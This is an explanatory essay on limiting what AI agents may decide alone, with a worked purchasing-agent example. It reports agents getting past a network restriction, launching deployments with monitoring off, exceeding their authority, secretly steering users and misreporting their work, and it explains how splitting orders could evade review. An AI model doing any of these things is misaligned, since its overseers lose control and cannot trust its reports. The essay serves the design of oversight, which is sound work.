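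OpenAI has described an incident in which people were slow to stop an agent even though the monitoring worked well. In September 2026, the agent got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

Because people can't review everything, Pistillo and colleagues ask companies to say which decisions they will never delegate to AI. Their examples include starting an expensive training run, deploying a new model and weakening the oversight of agents. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but has not said which. Pistillo and colleagues also ask governments to require companies to disclose these lists, but do not propose a legal ban on delegating the decisions.

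A published list would give outsiders a definite standard to hold a company to, but it would have to define "expensive" with a number. An agent barred from starting one large run might then start twenty small ones that add up to the same thing, as some bank customers split deposits to stay under a reporting threshold.

An outsider could check for an authorised person's signature, but that person might have signed without careful review. In one trial cited in the report, people whose AI agent was secretly promoting an option chose that option 86 per cent of the time. The report gives no figure for how often they would have chosen it without the agent's advice, so the size of the agent's influence is unclear.

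Apollo suggests testing human decision-makers by planting flawed proposals and counting how many they reject. Companies already test their AI monitors in a similar way, but none has published such a test of its human reviewers. Apollo tests monitors for Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might gain business if governments required more testing. That does not make the idea bad, and American law already requires similar tests of medical laboratories, which must analyse samples whose contents only the inspectors know.

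Planted errors would work better for routine review than for the largest decisions. A reviewer who sees hundreds of code changes a week might not realise that a few were planted. A chief executive approves very few large training runs, and would probably learn that one was planted from the staff who would have to carry it out. There would also be too few tests to learn much. If executives rejected four out of five flawed proposals, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true success rate would run from about 28 to 99 per cent.

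Pistillo and colleagues also argue that companies should report cases in which an agent makes a decision reserved for people. This has arguably happened already. They cite OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had launched deployments with monitoring switched off, and weakening oversight is one of the decisions they would reserve for people. The public knows about these deployments because OpenAI chose to disclose them.

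### Anthropic's acceleration test

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This is closer to the feared outcome than a count of code or chip-hours, because it concerns the speed of progress itself. But it is difficult to apply, since someone has to measure how fast models are improving, estimate how fast they would have improved without AI's help, and rule out other causes such as more chips or staff.

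Anthropic told investors in a filing of 2 November 2026 that it might soon meet this definition. An independent assessment that METR published three days later found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the company's own AI systems were probably contributing. AI may not account for all of the speedup, and progress on well-specified tasks may not reflect progress on vaguer ones.

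Although METR had unusual access, outsiders still cannot check its conclusion. Pistillo and colleagues call the assessment the most extensive so far, but note that the public version omits most of the decisive evidence. METR also planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety, but that part of the assessment was dropped midway. For now, the public has to rely on Anthropic to say when it has crossed this threshold.

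A company's response to crossing its own threshold matters as much as where the threshold is set. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its policy still contains thresholds, but reaching one no longer guarantees a pause.

Anthropic's later statements show why it is unwilling to stop alone. Scientific American reports that the company has argued a pause would hold only if the other leading companies took part. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build the technology first and because it could bring great benefits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, which is a standard for Anthropic itself to judge rather than a rule.

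Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, and he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement with China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic encourages everyone else to go faster by competing at the frontier. He also thinks its standards are still far too low, although Anthropic says it sets an example of good practice for other companies.

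Anthropic has a serious reason not to pause alone, since a company that stopped could lose its influence without making anyone safer. But the same reason would apply to any later threshold as long as one capable rival kept going. If a company can abandon a commitment because of competition, it is likely to do so when competition is strongest, which is also when people would most want the commitment to hold.

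### A two-week wait

Anthropic has nonetheless accepted some delay without waiting for its rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and said it had used the delay to fix more than 18,000 security problems.

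A wait measured in days is a bright line that anyone can understand, and Amodei presents it as a speed limit rather than a ban. The wait slows the cycle in which each model helps to build the next, and gives people some time to study a model before they rely on it. The choice of fourteen days is arbitrary, and Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait.

The effect might be small. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI development. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is short because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Such forecasts depend heavily on their assumptions, but this basic reason is sound. Amodei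 had earlier hoped that slowing down could gain a year or two, which this rule alone would probably not achieve.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article by a software developer, objects that outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic is keeping to the wait. Only Anthropic knows when it finished training a model and what its staff then used it for. Safety, security and alignment research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. The article also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus in October, and kept releasing new products in the meantime.

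His criticism applies less to a legal version of the rule. A law could require companies to record when each training run ended and to log every internal use of the model. An evaluator working inside the company could then compare the dates, which is much easier than estimating how far AI has accelerated research. The exemption for safety work would still require judgement, so the evaluator would have to review some of the exempt projects and decide whether they were helping to build the next model.

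## A worked limit on what an AI agent may decide alone

Businesses now give AI agents routine work such as ordering supplies, buying advertisements and refunding customers. Each business has to decide which steps an agent may take without asking. A business can watch its own purchasing agent more closely than outsiders can observe an AI company's research, so an ordinary purchase is a good case for working out what drawbacks a limit would have and how it could fail.

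### What the limit could measure

A limit on decision authority needs a scale. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels, defined by the role that remains for the user:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over at any time |
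| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and feedback while the agent plans and does the work |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the logs and can only switch the agent off |

The developer chooses the agent's level of autonomy, which need not rise with its ability. A developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every step. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could test agents and certify the highest level at which each may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or setting.

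A business that wants to save staff time will probably choose level 4, but then somebody has to define a "consequential" action. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may find it hard to recognise one. They also point out that an agent needing only a quick approval to earn money may be about as risky as one needing no approval. The level must therefore be combined with a second measure, such as money, reversibility or time.

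Money is the easiest of these to count, and the amount is known before the agent acts. For example, *Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agent with a $20,000 limit that must get approval before it buys $25,000 of television advertising. But money is a poor proxy for some kinds of harm, since an agent can delete a company's customer records without spending anything.

A limit based on reversibility comes closer to addressing what people fear. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compares moving a file to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, with deleting it permanently. That distinction is clear, but many business decisions are only partly reversible. A buyer who cancels an order and pays a 20 per cent fee has undone most of it, and the company would need another threshold to decide whether that counts as reversible.

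A limit on unsupervised time suits work whose results appear late. In *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?*, Popov, an advertising executive, describes an agent that moves $1,000 an hour into a new mix of advertisements. The first useful sales figures take 48 hours to arrive, and by then the agent has committed $48,000 to an untested idea. Popov would let it spend perhaps $12,000 on such a test before it had to show results or ask again. At that rate, the agent would have to stop after 12 hours.

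### Where developers draw the line

Software developers have worked with capable agents for longer than most people, and many have firm views on what to delegate. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI in their work. They sorted 1,535 answers from 448 people on a different five-level scale:

1. AI plays no part.
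2. AI makes suggestions, and the developer decides and does the work.
3. AI does the work, but it takes effect only after the developer approves it.
4. AI decides and acts unless the developer vetoes it.
5. AI decides and acts on its own.

Developers kept the decision (levels 1 to 3) in 74 per cent of answers, accepted level 4 in 10 per cent and accepted level 5 in 16 per cent. The median answer was level 3, so the typical developer was happy for AI to write the code but wanted to approve it.

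Developers were more willing to hand over testing and security checks than coding, and less willing to hand over design, planning, mentoring and communication, where the median was level 2. Some said design mistakes were serious and hard to reverse. Others thought mentoring should come from a person.

Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI do the work at all. One said of code review that "marking my approval puts my name on it". Those who saw a task as part of their professional identity were less likely to let AI make the decisions. Developers with a heavy workload, experience with AI or a tolerance for risk were more willing to give up the final decision.

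These opinions come from developers at one company that strongly favours AI, and only 448 of the 8,000 invited gave usable answers. Three AI models sorted the answers, although two researchers checked a sample and agreed closely with the models. What developers said they would accept may also differ from what they do when they are tired. The workload finding matters most for setting a limit, because a limit that sends people too many cases may make them want to stop deciding.

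### An invented purchasing agent

Suppose a manufacturer lets a purchasing agent commit up to $10,000 on an order without approval. The agent places 400 orders a day. Of these, 380 are within the limit and average $2,000, so the agent commits $760,000 a day without review. An employee spends 15 minutes reviewing each of the other 20, or five hours a day.

The limit controls the size of a single mistake but not the total. If all 380 orders rose to $10,000, the agent would commit $3.8 million a day, five times the usual amount, without breaking the rule.

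A cautious manager might lower the limit to $5,000. Assume that this brings the number of reviews to 60 and that the 40 extra orders average $7,000:

| | Limit of $10,000 | Limit of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders reviewed each day | 20 | 60 |
| Hours of review | 5 | 15 |
| Orders not reviewed | 380 | 340 |
| Money committed without review | $760,000 | $480,000 |

The review load triples, while the money spent without review falls by 37 per cent. If an employee costs $60 an hour, the ten extra hours cost $600 a day. The extra review pays for itself if it stops one worthless $7,000 order about every 12 days, or roughly one in every 470 of the orders between $5,000 and $10,000. *SoK* (2026), a review of security for agents that buy and pay, describes the general trade-off between loose limits, which allow large unauthorised transactions, and tight ones, which obstruct legitimate work.

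The right limit therefore depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, which the company may not know at first. It could start at $5,000 and raise the limit if careful reviewers rarely found anything wrong. But the reviewers would need enough time. If the company gave one employee the same five hours for 60 orders, he would have five minutes for each and would be more likely to rubber-stamp them. The Microsoft survey suggests that he might also start asking for a higher limit, regardless of the agent's record.

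### Splitting a $36,000 purchase

Now suppose the factory needs four pumps at $9,000 each. A single order for $36,000 would go to a reviewer, but four separate orders would not, just as cash deposits of $9,500 avoid a bank's report.

The company's first response is to have the ordering system add up what the agent has committed to each supplier in a calendar month and send a reviewer any order that takes the total above $10,000. The first pump still goes through. The second would bring the total to $18,000, so a reviewer sees it before the company commits the remaining $27,000.

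This total does not help if the agent buys the pumps from four suppliers, or from one supplier that trades under four names. It also sends harmless orders to a person for review. A supplier that sells the factory $2,000 of packaging every working day would reach $10,000 after five days, and the other 17 orders that month would all need review. The company could avoid most of this work by approving a monthly contract for packaging in advance.

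The second response is a daily cap of $900,000 on everything the agent commits without review. The cap does nothing about the pumps, because adding $36,000 to a normal day brings the total to only $796,000. But it would stop an agent that had gone badly wrong and was placing hundreds of orders.

The cap blocks some legitimate orders on busy days. If the daily total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $70,000, it would go over $900,000 on about 2 per cent of days, or five or six working days a year. A lower cap would stop a faulty agent sooner but would interrupt normal business more often.

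The third response is a backstop standard. The company tells the agent to treat orders that meet one need as one purchase, and to ask about any order the company might not want. This covers pumps ordered from four suppliers, and also a single $9,000 pump that nobody needs. A prosecutor must prove why a bank customer split a transaction, but the company isn't punishing anyone, so it can count the four orders as one whatever the agent's reason for splitting them.

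An auditor still has to find the four orders. Checking a random 19 of the 380 unreviewed orders each day takes another four and three-quarter hours and has about a 19 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of including at least one of the four pumps. If the agent splits ten purchases this way, the chance of picking at least one of the 40 orders rises to 87 per cent. Random audits are therefore better at detecting repeated splitting than at stopping a particular purchase, and the auditor must also realise that a sampled pump is part of a larger purchase.

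Pochampally's experiments give the company reason to be cautious about letting the agent apply the standard itself, though doing so could save the auditor's time. Ten AI models judged whether an agent should go ahead with a proposed action or ask the user first. They then carried out the same tasks with simulated tools, and every model asked less often than its own judgements implied. One model chose to ask in 47.5 per cent of its judgements but asked in only 4.2 per cent of the tasks. The two settings differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show what caused the drop.

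Written rules worked much better. When a policy determined the right answer, the three models tested scored between 97.3 and 100 per cent, and in all six of their errors they asked an unnecessary question. These were short, artificial cases, but they suggest that an agent will follow a limit of "$10,000" more reliably than an instruction to "ask if in doubt". People found the vague cases hard too. All three human judges agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios.

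*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a related difficulty in testing agents. If researchers state the permitted scope in the instructions, an agent can follow the text instead of working out the boundary for itself. The test then no longer shows whether the agent can find the boundary, but a company has good reason to state the scope, since it would rather have its agent follow clear instructions than guess.

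### What changes when the regulated party is software

A human buyer might place 50 orders on a busy day, while software can place thousands in an hour. If the purchasing agent began placing 1,000 orders an hour at $9,000 each, it would reach the $900,000 cap in six minutes. Without the cap, it would commit $9 million in an hour, perhaps before anyone noticed.

Small transactions can also add up at this speed. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, relays a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. An accounting agent at a financial company repeatedly tried to correct a faulty record, making more than 15,000 paid requests to other software in under an hour. The requests cost about $50,000 in total, or a little over $3 each. A cap on total spending would have stopped the agent, even though each request was too small to exceed any sensible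 limit on a single transaction.

Agents can also pass work to other agents. If each new agent received its own daily cap of $900,000, ten agents could commit $9 million. *Concordat* (2026) describes software for running agents, which prevents this by subtracting whatever one agent gives another from the first agent's own allowance, so they cannot spend the same money twice. An early version mistakenly accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $10,000 could have given another agent minus $5,000 and been left with $15,000. The developers fixed the error, but it shows that a numerical limit can fail if the program tracking it miscounts.

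Training may create a different problem, because developers often reward agents for finishing tasks. Suppose reviewers refuse one large order in ten, while orders below the limit always go through. An agent that sometimes splits large purchases into orders below the limit will then complete more of them, so training will make splitting more common. This could happen even if nobody intended it and the agent was not trying to avoid review. A human buyer can fall into the same habit, but he may fear for his job. His habit also doesn't automatically spread to other buyers, whereas every copy of a trained model shares what it learned.

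That is a prediction, and the closest evidence concerns a partial payment instead of a split one. In a test from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an operator asked a customer-service agent with a $500 limit for an immediate refund of $1,200. The agent should have passed the request to someone with more authority. In 60 runs it never paid more than $500, but in nine it wrongly paid a partial refund that the customer had not agreed to accept. The test covered one situation and does not show that training caused the behaviour.

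Popov advises keeping the budget out of the agent's goals, because "a ceiling the agent is rewarded for reaching stops being a ceiling". For the purchasing agent, this would mean giving no credit in training for using up the allowance, and the same credit for asking about the pumps as for buying them.

### Evidence that agents exceed their authority

Some agents also go beyond what their users have authorised. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority, and ran each task with four recent models under various settings. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent depending on the setting. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference overall.

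In matched pairs of tasks, the agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 per cent of runs) than when the researchers planted malicious instructions (17.6 per cent). A company that protects its agent only against hackers would therefore miss many of these failures. Whether the forbidden action would directly harm someone made no clear difference to how often the agents exceeded their authority.

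The overall rate is probably higher than it would be in everyday use, because Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from cases in which agents had already failed. They also left the forbidden actions technically possible, so they could see what the agents chose to do. But they counted only violations they had defined in advance, and the agents may have committed others.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the rest. Asking may not have caused the difference, since agents may have asked more often in tasks where the boundary was easier to see. The simulated user also answered every question and refused every forbidden proposal, which a busy employee might not do.

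OpenAI found similar problems in its own tests and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026, partly because the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model also sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it had become less likely to give up on hard tasks. Such persistence is useful in an agent unless the obstacle is a deliberate limit.

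OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. By then it had cut off its most capable models' internet access and resumed training them (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). It relied partly on that barrier instead of trusting the models to stay within their instructions.

### Stopping an order before it happens

Software is easier to regulate than people in one respect. A speed camera records a driver who has already broken the limit, but a company can make its payment system reject a payment before any money moves. In the refund test, when the agent used a payment tool with no built-in limit, a refund went through in 54 of 60 runs.

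*Provable Compliance* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for a procurement agent that may pay up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent can read invoices and propose payments but cannot make them on its own authority. A separate system checks the exact payment against both limits and then issues a single-use permission. If the agent always pays the maximum, it can make only five payments a month.

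A company can also keep a complete record, which French labour inspectors and New York's auditors did not have. The record should come from the payment system, since the agent's own account may be wrong, as OpenAI found. The manufacturer could then test the orders for bunching. If a smooth distribution would put six orders a day between $9,000 and $10,000 and the records contain 20, someone should investigate.

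The company could then give copies of the same agent the same simulated purchases, with a limit of $10,000 for some copies and $20,000 for others. Police cannot run this kind of experiment on drivers. If the cluster of orders just below $10,000 moved to just below $20,000 under the higher limit, the limit would be causing it. The company could then retrain the agent and repeat the test before letting it spend real money.

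In a dispute, Google's Agent Payments Protocol can show what information each party saw, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) warns that it does not help a user whose agent buys something unapproved. Banks may treat the purchase as authorised because the user gave the agent access, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*. One expert it interviewed recommends giving the agent a separate account with a small balance. The balance caps the agent's spending even if it ignores its instructions.

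Users can also remove a block without realising it. In September 2026 Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the reviewer Matt Robb was selling, and gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb had chosen "Always" when Muse asked for permission, but thought it would still check with him about offers (Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*). Meta said it would make the prompt clearer. Requiring separate approval for any sale above, say, $100 would have protected him even after he clicked "Always".

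A payment limit also covers only payments. If the manufacturer's agent can send email, it might accept a supplier's $36,000 offer that way, and the company could owe the money before the payment system received any request. To prevent this, the company would have to stop the agent from accepting offers outside the ordering system and tell its suppliers that only a numbered purchase order counts as acceptance.
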